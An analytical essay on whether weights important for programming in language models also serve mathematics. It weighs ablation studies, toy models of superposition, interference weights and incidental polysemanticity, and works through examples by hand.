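A set of weights can serve both skills even if no single weight in it does. For example, weights A and B might help only with programming, while weights C and D help only with mathematics. It is easy to build such a set by combining a few weights that matter for programming with a few that matter for mathematics.

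Each weight in the set may instead do two unrelated jobs. In that case, all four weights help the model both close brackets in programs and add prices in word problems. This case is closest to the neuron in InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces and car fronts.

The members may instead share one job that both coding and mathematics need. For example, A, B, C and D might together add two numbers, which the model does to total a bill in a word problem and to work out the length of a list in a program. If the job were broader, such as keeping track of what the text has already mentioned, nearly every skill might need it.

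Different experiments tell these arrangements apart:

| Experiment | Separate members | Two jobs each | One shared job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all four and test both skills | both get worse | both get worse | both get worse |
| Remove A and test both skills | only programming gets worse | both get worse | both get worse |
| Remove all four and test programs that need no addition | programs get worse | programs get worse | programs are unharmed |

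Kim and colleagues ran only the kind of experiment in the top row, where the three columns agree. Removing one member is enough to recognise separate members. To tell two jobs from one shared job, the experimenter has to sort the tasks by what they require, which means guessing what the job is. If the experimenter guessed addition but the four weights actually counted, many programs without addition would get worse too, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the weights had two jobs.

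A real set of 200,000 weights can also mix all three arrangements. Removing a single weight would probably have no measurable effect, so the experimenter would have to divide the set into large groups. One way is to compute the importance score again on mathematical text. Some weights in the set might matter for code but hardly for mathematics, and removing only those would show whether the model can lose its programming ability and keep its mathematical ability.

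### From joint damage to polysemanticity

Calling the set polysemantic because its removal harms both skills takes four premises:

1. Removing the set lowers the scores on HumanEval and GSM8K.
2. If removing a set of weights lowers a test score, the model uses those weights for the skill that the test measures.
3. Programming and mathematics are unrelated skills.
4. Anything that a model uses for two unrelated skills is polysemantic.

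The scores almost certainly fell. A drop from 1,012 solved problems to 31 is far too large to be chance, and the HumanEval score fell too, even allowing for doubts about its baseline.

It is less certain that a lower score means a lost skill. A test score also depends on the format of the answer, and removing weights can change the format without changing the skill. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) describes a case where this raised the score. Suppressing about 16,000 weights in Qwen3 raised its GSM8K score substantially, but its score under a more flexible reading of the answers rose only slightly. The model's mathematics had barely changed, but it had begun to write shorter solutions in the required format, which were less likely to reach the length limit.

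Removing weights can also damage the form of an answer. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that models built for mathematics or code had trouble ending their answers properly after losing a moderate share of their neurons. A model that reaches the right number and then keeps writing may pass or fail depending on how the scoring program finds the answer.

The other benchmarks in the Coding Spot study partly test whether the damage was confined to long answers, because multiple-choice questions do not require them. If the average covers all five general tasks, the four besides GSM8K dropped by an average of about 16 points after the small cut, so the damage also affected tasks with short answers. But GSM8K dropped by 74 points, and neither guessing nor a lower baseline explains the whole difference. Small errors may have accumulated in long solutions, or the removed weights may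 have been particularly important for calculation. Reading a sample of the failed answers would help to decide between these explanations.

The premise that programming and mathematics are unrelated is the least plausible of the four. Programs count, compare and add, and both a program and a worked solution carry intermediate results from one step to the next. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) provides evidence that such common elements can fail. It removed a single layer at a time from Qwen and Llama models. Removing certain layers severely reduced performance on both GSM8K and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, but did less damage to the ability to summarise news articles. Some of the damaged models could no longer do simple sums such as "(7 + 5) − 6".

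Failed arithmetic would explain many of the lost points on GSM8K and perhaps some on HumanEval+. If arithmetic also failed in the Coding Spot experiment, coding and mathematics failed for a related reason. The set of weights would then be at most multifaceted, not polysemantic, as Olah and colleagues use those terms.

Whether the last premise is true depends on what "anything" covers. A set of weights can serve two unrelated skills even if each weight serves only one, just as a hospital can treat hearts and teeth without any of its doctors treating both. The pruning experiment removed layers, and in the smallest Llama 3 model the neurons of one layer hold about 176 million weights. If removing a layer harms both programming and mathematics, it does not follow that each of those weights contributes to both. The same is true of a set of 200,000 weights, even though it is much smaller.

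If we called any set of weights polysemantic when removing it harms two unrelated skills, the argument would only need to show that the skills are unrelated and that removal harms both. But the word would then also apply to whole layers and to the entire model, and it would no longer imply anything about a single neuron or weight.

### Neurons that prefer code

The Coding Spot study chose weights that matter for code without checking what else they matter for. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, chose neurons by comparison instead. They measured each neuron's average activation, ignoring its sign, on English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. A neuron's code share is

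$$\sigma_{\text{code}} = \frac{M_{\text{code}}}{M_{\text{code}} + M_{\text{English}} + M_{\text{Spanish}} + M_{\text{Chinese}}}$$

where each $M$ is the average for one kind of text. A neuron that is equally active on all four has a share of 0.25. One with an average of 0.9 on code and 0.2 on each of the others has a share of $0.9/1.5 = 0.6$. A neuron that works hard on every kind of text gets no credit for it, and Armstrong and colleagues also set aside the 0.1% of neurons with the highest activations overall.

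They then set the activations of the 2% of neurons with the highest code share to zero and tested three models on 150 problems from GSM8K. They did the same with the 2% that most preferred each of the other languages, and with 2% chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
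| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 points more than removing random ones. With 150 problems, differences of a few points mean little. Removing random neurons from the Qwen model even seemed to improve its score by 5 points. The effect of removing the code neurons is much larger than that and appears in all three models.

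General damage to the models is an unlikely cause of the lost points. On average, removing the neurons for one kind of text made the correct next token 6 to 29 times less likely on that text, depending on the model, and barely changed the loss on the other three kinds. Predicting the next token of an existing text is easier than writing a whole solution, though, so errors that build up over a long answer could still account for some of the lost points. In the Llama model, removing the English or Chinese neurons also lowered the mathematics score, by 13 and 10 points respectively. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the Chinese effect to mathematical content in the Chinese training text, but they assumed this content was there and did not measure it.

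This is better evidence than the Coding Spot study for a real connection between programming and mathematics, and it fits the idea of one shared job well. Mathematics was not among the four kinds of text in the comparison, so a neuron that responds to numerals would count as a code neuron if it was more active on programs than on Wikipedia articles or translated sentences, as it would be. The model might well use the same neuron for GSM8K.

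But the other arrangements remain possible. Two per cent of Mistral-7B's neurons is more than 9,000, so different neurons in the code set could serve different skills. Many neurons in these sets prefer code only mildly. In the Llama model, only 0.65% of all neurons had a share above 0.6 for any of the four kinds of text, so at least two-thirds of its code set did not exceed that level. Mathematics could depend on these less specialised neurons while the strongly code-specific ones contribute nothing to it.

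A second comparison by Armstrong and colleagues provides some evidence against neurons that serve only mathematics. They repeated the measurement with questions from four groups of academic subjects, one of them quantitative. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.6 for any group. Removing the neurons most selective for one group also harmed performance on the others, on average by at least two-fifths as much. However, all the questions were in English, and a neuron active on many subjects may still affect the answers in only one. A more direct test would add mathematical text to the original four kinds of text and remove only the code neurons inactive on it. If GSM8K scores then held steady while programming scores collapsed, the neurons that mathematics relies on would have to be among those that also respond to mathematical text.

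## Superposition: more features than dimensions

In a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can be at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than $d$ features as directions, some of them must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, a reading of another feature picks up part of it. If a language model packs its features this way, the same weights could serve programming and mathematics even if the two skills had no operation in common.

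### When a network packs its features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of $n$ features into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then to restore the list. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b)$$

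Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stands for feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that same direction and adds a constant $b_i$, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in feature $i$ counts.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When all the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

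Two features in one dimension are enough to show why sparsity and importance matter. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability $p$, independently of the other. The network could store the first feature and ignore the second, which costs $I_2\,p$ on average. Or it could store $h = x_1 - x_2$ and read the features as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are then correct unless both features are active, in which case $h$ is zero and the network misses both. The average cost is $(I_1 + I_2)\,p^2$, so sharing the dimension is cheaper when

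$$p < \frac{I_2}{I_1 + I_2}$$

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this example for two equally important features, where sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. If an error in the second feature counts only a tenth as much as an error in the first, sharing is better only when $p$ is below 1/11, about 9%.

Sharing depends on the ReLU. Without it, the readout for feature 1 would be $-1$ whenever feature 2 was active alone. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of either feature leaves half its variance unexplained, however rare the features are. In a network with no nonlinear step, storing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss.

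The compressed numbers in this model are not neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. In a variant with ten features and five true neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that some neurons represented one feature and others represented several, sometimes in the same network. Polysemantic neurons became more common as the features became sparser. Superposition can therefore produce polysemantic neurons, although they also have other causes.

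### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to work out by hand. Let the five directions have length 1 and stand 72 degrees apart. Two neighbours then have an overlap (dot product) of $\cos 72° = 0.309$, and two directions that are not neighbours have an overlap of $\cos 144° = -0.809$. The table shows what the network reads for each feature before it applies a threshold or ReLU, when the active features have the value 1:

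| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |

With one feature active, ReLU removes the two negative readings, and a bias of $-0.309$ removes the other two. This eliminates the interference but lowers the active feature's reading to 0.691. Making every direction about a fifth longer and changing the bias to $-0.447$ brings the reading back to 1. The trained networks similarly used a slight negative bias and longer directions to compensate for it.

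When features 1 and 3 are active, the same threshold makes the network output the wrong feature. Each active feature reads 0.191, which is below the threshold, so both become zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.618, or 0.309 after the threshold, and is the only feature in the output. Features 1 and 2 are neighbours and don't cause this error. When both are active, each reads 1.309, or 1 after the threshold, and the other three read zero.

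These errors matter more when features are often active at the same time. If each of the five is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2.3% have two or more. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs have two or more, and the pentagon is a poor arrangement. The arrangement also depends on how often each feature is active relative to the others. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent than the rest, the other directions moved away from it. When they made it much rarer, the network stopped representing it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs.

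The number of directions whose overlaps all stay below a fixed small limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a large model has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of the smallest Llama 3 model, have an average squared overlap of 1/4,096, so a typical overlap is about 1/64, or 0.016. If 100 other features are active with strength 1, their combined interference in the reading of any one feature is typically about $\sqrt{100}/64 = 0.16$. A threshold can remove most errors of that size.

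### Computing with overlapping directions

Weights come into the argument when a network does something with its features. Take a mechanism that reads along a direction $r_1$ and writes along a direction $u_1$, and a second one that reads along $r_2$ and writes along $u_2$. A single matrix can do both jobs:

$$M = u_1 r_1^{\mathsf T} + u_2 r_2^{\mathsf T}$$

Each entry of $M$ is the sum of the two mechanisms' contributions. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are at right angles, we can rotate the input coordinates so that the mechanisms occupy different columns. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are at right angles, we can rotate the output coordinates so that they occupy different rows. But if both the reading directions and the writing directions overlap, at least one entry contains a part of both mechanisms in any rotated coordinates, and zeroing that entry damages both. Subtracting $u_1 r_1^{\mathsf T}$ would remove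 the first mechanism without damaging the second, but an experimenter who zeroes individual weights cannot do that.

A block that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons cannot give each function its own neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues (2024) found a way to share neurons when computing the logical AND of two features, which is 1 when both are active. They connect each neuron to a random selection of features and give it a bias of $-1$, so it fires only when at least two of its features are active. To read "A and B", they average over all the neurons connected to both A and B.

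Suppose each connection exists with a probability of 10%. When only A and B are active, every neuron in the average for "A and B" has the value 1, so the reading is 1. When only A and C are active, about a tenth of those neurons are also connected to C and fire, so the reading for "A and B" is about 0.1 instead of 0. A neuron connected to ten features contributes to 45 different ANDs, and no AND depends on a single neuron.

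Theorists have asked how many neurons such schemes need. The bounds below are written as they appear in Shi and colleagues' paper. For large numbers, $O$ means "at most proportional to" and $\Omega$ means "at least proportional to". A tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in a reading.

| Task | Neurons $m$ |
|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs of $d$ features, each with its own input coordinate (Hänni and colleagues) | $O(\varepsilon^{-2}\log^8 d)$ |
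| The same, with the $d$ features in superposition | $\widetilde{O}(\varepsilon^{-2}\sqrt{d})$ |
| Any requested list of $d'$ ANDs, lower bound (Adler and Shavit, 2024) | $\Omega(\sqrt{d'\log d'})$ |
| The same, by an explicit construction | $O(\sqrt{d'}\log d')$ |

The first two rows assume a fixed limit on how many features are active at once, and the last allows at most two. The lower bound applies to a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision whose weights can be set to produce any list of a given length. It implies that a network of width $m$ can compute at most $d' = O(m^2/\log m)$ features, far fewer than the $2^{O(m)}$ that a layer of that width can store.

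A layer of width $m$ has about $m^2$ weights, so for large $m$ the limit allows many more functions than neurons but fewer functions than weights. Functions must share neurons when a layer computes more functions than it has neurons, but this doesn't require any single weight to serve several functions. A weight must do so only when the directions overlap on both sides, as in the matrix $M$. The complete set of pairwise ANDs can need fewer weights because one short rule describes all of it. None of these results is a practical estimate. For a million features, for example, $\log_2^8 d$ is about 25 billion.

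It is also unclear how readily training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over networks with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues (2025) reported that such a network reached a lower loss than it could by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the set-up mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

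Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss. When trained on squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more heavily, it handled all 100 features approximately. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When they copied one feature's pattern of activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to that other feature in every pair they tried. In this task, training produced real sharing of neurons only under an unusual loss.

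### Interference weights in a small transformer

If superposition makes many connections in a trained language model share few dimensions, some of those connections should be side effects that training could not remove without making the model worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such side effects in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained on English text and program code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions in its residual stream.

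The most direct path through this model goes from the current token's code to the scores for the next token. It connects each of 4,096 current tokens to each of 4,096 possible next tokens, which makes about 16.8 million connections, but only about 2.1 million weights determine them all. Changing one number in the code for the token "IN" alters its connection to every possible next token.

Turner and colleagues call such end-to-end connections virtual weights, and they calculated them for the whole model. Since its MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, they replaced the MLP block with a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the block using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. The result had about 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred for every real one. They gave each virtual weight two scores:

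- Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or for worse.
- Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove it. A weight with negative helpfulness makes the predictions worse.

An interference weight has almost no effect or a harmful one. The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It persists because other parts of the model nearly always override it, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". This example does not depend on the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

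Most virtual weights mattered little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, meaning the probability of the correct token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. The size of a virtual weight poorly predicted its usefulness, and there were helpful and harmful weights at every size. But the most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and in each part of the model the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm done by the others.

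Training thus seems to keep harmful side effects small, but deleting weights can still do damage because the weights are shared. A virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so no edit to the real weights removes just one virtual weight. Deleting a single real weight changes thousands of virtual weights, including helpful ones.

### Evidence from larger language models

In full-sized models, the evidence for superposition is clearest at the output. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that language models represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. They ask whether the resulting overlaps could explain why larger models predict text better.

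They first trained a version of the toy model with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, and used a penalty on the weights to control how tightly it packed features into those dimensions. With little packing, the network stored only the most frequent features, and its loss depended on how frequent the features it left out were. With strong packing, it stored nearly all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. The average squared overlap between directions in $m$ dimensions is about $1/m$, and the loss also fell in proportion to $1/m$ over a wide range of feature frequencies.

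Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. In the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores, the average squared overlap between tokens roughly followed $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, so doubling the width cuts that part by almost half, close to what the toy model predicts.

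The overlaps are not surprising, because some overlap is unavoidable with more tokens than dimensions, and random directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. The match in the loss is more informative, but wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so width may not be the only cause. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the output matrix and treats each token as a single feature. It does not show how the intermediate layers represent features, including those used for programming or arithmetic.

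In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 152 transformers of different shapes at twelve fixed sizes, up to 50 million weights, to separate width from total size. Their measure combines how strongly a model's output responds to changes in its input with how much the responses to different changes overlap. Among models of the same size, from 10 million weights upwards, those with lower loss scored lower on this measure. Models with 1 million and 1.6 million weights showed no such pattern. Because the measure mixes strength with overlap and does not count features, it is only indirect evidence about superposition.

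The main evidence for superposition in the middle of a model comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with almost 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of these features were never active in a test on ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token. Many had recognisable meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code, and changing them changed the model's behaviour accordingly.

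Millions of rarely active features in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions would fit superposition, but Templeton and colleagues assumed superposition as a hypothesis when they chose the method. The 12 million features are also not a count of what the model represents, because Templeton and colleagues chose how many features the autoencoder could have. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder can split one feature of a network into several. They also cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

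It is well established that some features in language models overlap. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much comes from other causes.

### The argument from superposition to shared weights

Superposition offers an explanation of why removing weights chosen for programming also ruined mathematics in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

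1. A language model represents and processes more features than it has dimensions and neurons.
2. It gives these features overlapping directions, so the mechanisms that read and write them share weights.
3. Programming and mathematics each depend on many such mechanisms, so some of those for programming share weights with some of those for mathematics.
4. Removing the shared weights damages mechanisms on both sides badly enough for the model to fail tests of both skills.

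Removing weights chosen for their importance to code will therefore also harm mathematics, even if the two skills share no operations. This would also explain why it is hard to find weights that matter only for programming, since in a densely packed model the weights most important to code would have other uses.

The first premise is very likely true at the output of a language model and plausible elsewhere. The toy models support the second, as does the tiny transformer, where the connections between 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions. The second premise is less certain for MLP neurons, because the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions shared neurons between functions under one loss but not under another.

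If packing were random, the third premise would almost certainly hold for any two skills that each use thousands of mechanisms. That includes programming and poetry, or programming and geography, so the premise doesn't explain why mathematics would be damaged more than poetry or geography. Explaining that would require a reason why a model would pack programming and mathematics together, or a reason why mathematics is unusually fragile.

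### Features that occur together

In the toy models, packing causes the least error for features that are rarely active at the same time. When two features are stored in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are active. Features that often coincide therefore suit this arrangement poorly. To test what networks do with them, Elhage and colleagues linked some features so that they were always active or inactive together, and made others mutually exclusive.

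When there was enough room, the networks tended to place linked features at right angles, where they do not interfere. With less room, they placed them side by side, like features 1 and 2 in the pentagon. With less still, they merged two linked features $a$ and $b$ into the single direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which lost the distinction between them. Mutually exclusive features tended to get opposite directions. In a larger network with two groups of linked features, the directions within each group were nearly at right angles, even though the network as a whole was densely packed.

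Programming and mathematics often occur together. Textbooks on numerical methods print code beside equations, and writing a program to solve a word problem takes both skills at once. If language models behave like the toy models, the features that both skills use at the same time should be either among the best separated or merged into one direction. Both skills would use a merged direction, which is closer to shared computation than to the accidental sharing in superposition.

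But each skill has many features, and not all of them coincide with those of another skill. A feature for Python indentation and one for the vocabulary of geometric proofs may almost never be active on the same token, so a model could represent them in overlapping directions with little interference. Superposition would then connect programming and mathematics mainly through their least related features. It would connect programming to recipes and poems in the same way, probably more often, since their features coincide with those for code even less.

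The toy results may not carry over in detail. Shi and colleagues describe later work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which features that often coincided formed clusters and helped reconstruct one another. They conclude that the arrangement depends on the distribution of the features and the training objective, not on correlation alone. Testing the prediction in a language model would require counting how often the features behind the two skills are active on the same token and measuring how much their directions overlap.

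### Which skills the damage should reach

As a rough illustration of the damage from deleting neurons, suppose that each of the 100 features in the 50-neuron network uses six neurons, assigned at random, and that each neuron serves twelve features. Deleting all six neurons of one feature destroys that feature. Each deleted neuron also served eleven other features, so the other features lose 66 of their 594 connections, or about 11%, with the loss spread about equally among them.

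Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the weights they chose for programming harmed performance on mathematics far more than on the four other tests of general ability. If random packing were the whole explanation, performance should have fallen about equally on all five.

When Armstrong and colleagues removed neurons that respond more to code, the model got worse at mathematics but hardly any worse at English, Spanish and Chinese text. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because they had chosen neurons that were less active on those three languages. Choosing neurons this way protected the languages but not mathematics, which was not part of the comparison.

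Superposition could still produce uneven losses across skills, because slight damage of any kind ruins long answers more often than short ones. Mathematics would then seem to depend on the weights used for coding only because its answers take more steps.

On this account, performance should also collapse on other tasks with many steps, such as retelling a long story in the right order, even if they don't involve programs or numbers. If the model could still do those tasks but not mathematics, random packing and long answers together could not explain the result. We can't tell from Kim and colleagues' scores whether this is the case, because GSM8K was the only one of their five general tests that required a long solution.

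## How functions can share weights without superposition

Two functions can share weights even in a network that has enough dimensions to keep them apart. A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show this.

### Two functions in four weights

Suppose that mechanism A passes the direction $(1, 1)$ through unchanged and ignores $(1, -1)$. Mechanism B doubles $(1, -1)$ and ignores $(1, 1)$. As matrices, the two mechanisms and the layer that performs both are

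$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A + B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles because their dot product is zero. There are only two of them in two dimensions, so this is not superposition. Each of the four weights still serves both mechanisms. The top-right weight, for example, is the sum of 0.5 from A and $-1$ from B.

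Setting the top-left weight to zero therefore damages both:

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(-0.5, 1)$ |
| $(1, -1)$ | $(2, -2)$ | $(0.5, -2)$ |

The new output for $(1, 1)$ equals $0.25 \cdot (1, 1) - 0.75 \cdot (1, -1)$. Mechanism A has lost three-quarters of its strength, and mechanism B's strength has fallen from 2 to 1.25. Each mechanism's input now also produces output along the other's direction. If A were part of programming and B part of mathematics, removing this one weight would harm both skills, although they share no operations and their directions do not interfere.

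The sharing in this example depends entirely on the coordinates. If we measure inputs and outputs along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ instead, the matrix has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and deleting either nonzero weight removes exactly one mechanism.

In the two-by-two layer, projecting out $(1, 1)$ leaves $(1, -1)$ unchanged. In superposition, projecting out one feature's direction also weakens the features that overlap with it. For example, in the pentagon of five features, projecting out the direction of feature 1 lowers the reading of an active neighbour from 1 to 0.90 and the reading of an active non-neighbour from 1 to 0.35.

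Shi and colleagues make the same point about activations. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, although the features are still at right angles and the network loses no information.

### Why training might leave features mixed

The axes of the residual stream are not special, so we should expect features to be rotated relative to them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that calling the stream's coordinates neurons is meaningless. In an MLP block, the nonlinear function makes training somewhat more likely to line features up with neurons.

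That reason may be weak when features are rare. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* argues that separating two features mostly helps on inputs where both are present. If each is independently present on 1% of inputs, both are present on only 0.01%. The pressure to separate them may then be smaller than the random noise in training.

There may also be many more mixed solutions than unmixed ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes trained networks whose neurons are polysemantic even though there are fewer features than neurons, and suggests that the larger number of mixed solutions is the likely reason. For example, if two features each use three of ten neurons, there are 120 possible sets of neurons for each feature and $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ arrangements of the pair. The features have no neuron in common in only 4,200 of these.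 If training were equally likely to find any arrangement, the features would share at least one neuron 71% of the time.

Some mixing may not involve feature directions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), in which multiplying one layer's activations by a constant changed an image classifier's label for a picture, in one case from a cougar to a fire screen. The direction of the activations stayed the same, so their size must also have affected the label. A neuron could therefore respond to unrelated things whose activations lie along the same direction but differ in size. However, the essay includes no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and it says that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

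### Collisions at the start of training

Two features can also end up on the same neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023). Their network resembles the toy model of superposition, except that it has at least as many hidden units $m$ as features $n$. Only one feature is active at a time. The training loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

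The penalty is lower for a feature represented by a single unit than for one spread over several. For a direction of length 1, the penalty is $\lambda$ if the direction lies along one unit and $2\lambda$ if it is spread evenly over four, with a weight of 0.5 on each.

At the start, each feature has a random weight to every unit. Let $W_i$ be the list of these weights for feature $i$. As long as other features do not interfere, a weight of size $w$ in this list changes at a rate proportional to

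$$(1 - \|W_i\|^2)\,w - \lambda$$

The first term makes $W_i$ longer until its length is close to 1, and large weights grow faster than small ones. The second term shrinks all weights by the same amount. If $\lambda = 0.01$ and the squared length is 0.9, weights above 0.1 grow and smaller ones shrink. When the squared length reaches 0.98, only weights above 0.5 still grow. Eventually only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

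Two features can begin with their largest weights on the same unit. Say that these features are dogs and aircraft. What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights:

- If the signs are the same, the network reads each feature as the other. Training shrinks one or both weights until they no longer share the unit.
- If the signs are opposite, a dog sets the unit to 1 and an aircraft sets it to $-1$, and the ReLU at the output keeps the two apart, as it does for two features stored in one dimension. The answer is perfect and the penalty is no higher than with separate units, so nothing in training pulls the features apart.

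Two given features start on the same unit with probability $1/m$, and their signs differ half the time. The expected number of shared units is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

With 256 features and 256 units, this gives 64 shared units, or a quarter of them. With 4,096 units, sixteen for every feature, it still gives four. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier account of the same research, reports experiments over this range whose results roughly matched the formula. The network would need more than 16,000 units to bring the expected number below one.

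Whether this counts as superposition depends on the definition. The usual one requires more features than dimensions, which this network does not have. The formal definition that Shi and colleagues adopt requires only that features overlap and that a decoder can recover them. It would include dogs and aircraft, which overlap because they lie in opposite directions. The two-by-two layer is a clearer example of sharing weights without superposition because it meets neither definition.

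The result may also depend on the training data. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that two features never appear together in the experiment. If a dog and an aircraft appeared together, their contributions would cancel and the network would miss both. The reader predicted that the sharing would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often appeared together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together in practice, but agreed that someone should test the effect.

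Language models also rarely use this kind of penalty, but Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the activations can have a similar effect. Starting values matter in other toy networks too. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), giving neurons a negative bias at the start of training produced more monosemantic neurons.

A plain ReLU neuron can't use positive activations for one feature and negative activations for another, because its activation is never negative. The gated neurons in Llama models can have strongly negative activations, so one of them could in principle represent a programming feature with positive values and a mathematical feature with negative values. But chance pairings like this, like random packing, don't explain why Kim and colleagues saw a larger loss in mathematics than in their other general tests.

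### Superposition that no neuron shows

A network can also have superposition without any polysemantic neurons. Suppose the residual stream stores five features in two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. An MLP block reads them with five ReLU neurons. Each neuron has its key along one of the five directions and a bias of $-0.309$. If only one feature is active at a time, each neuron fires only for its own feature, so all five neurons appear monosemantic and their activations give no sign that the features overlap.

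The overlap shows only when certain features occur together. For example, features 1 and 3 together make the neuron for feature 2 fire, but its activation is only 0.309, compared with 0.691 when feature 2 occurs alone. If features 1 and 3 occur together on one input in a thousand, a list of the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly may not include any of those cases.

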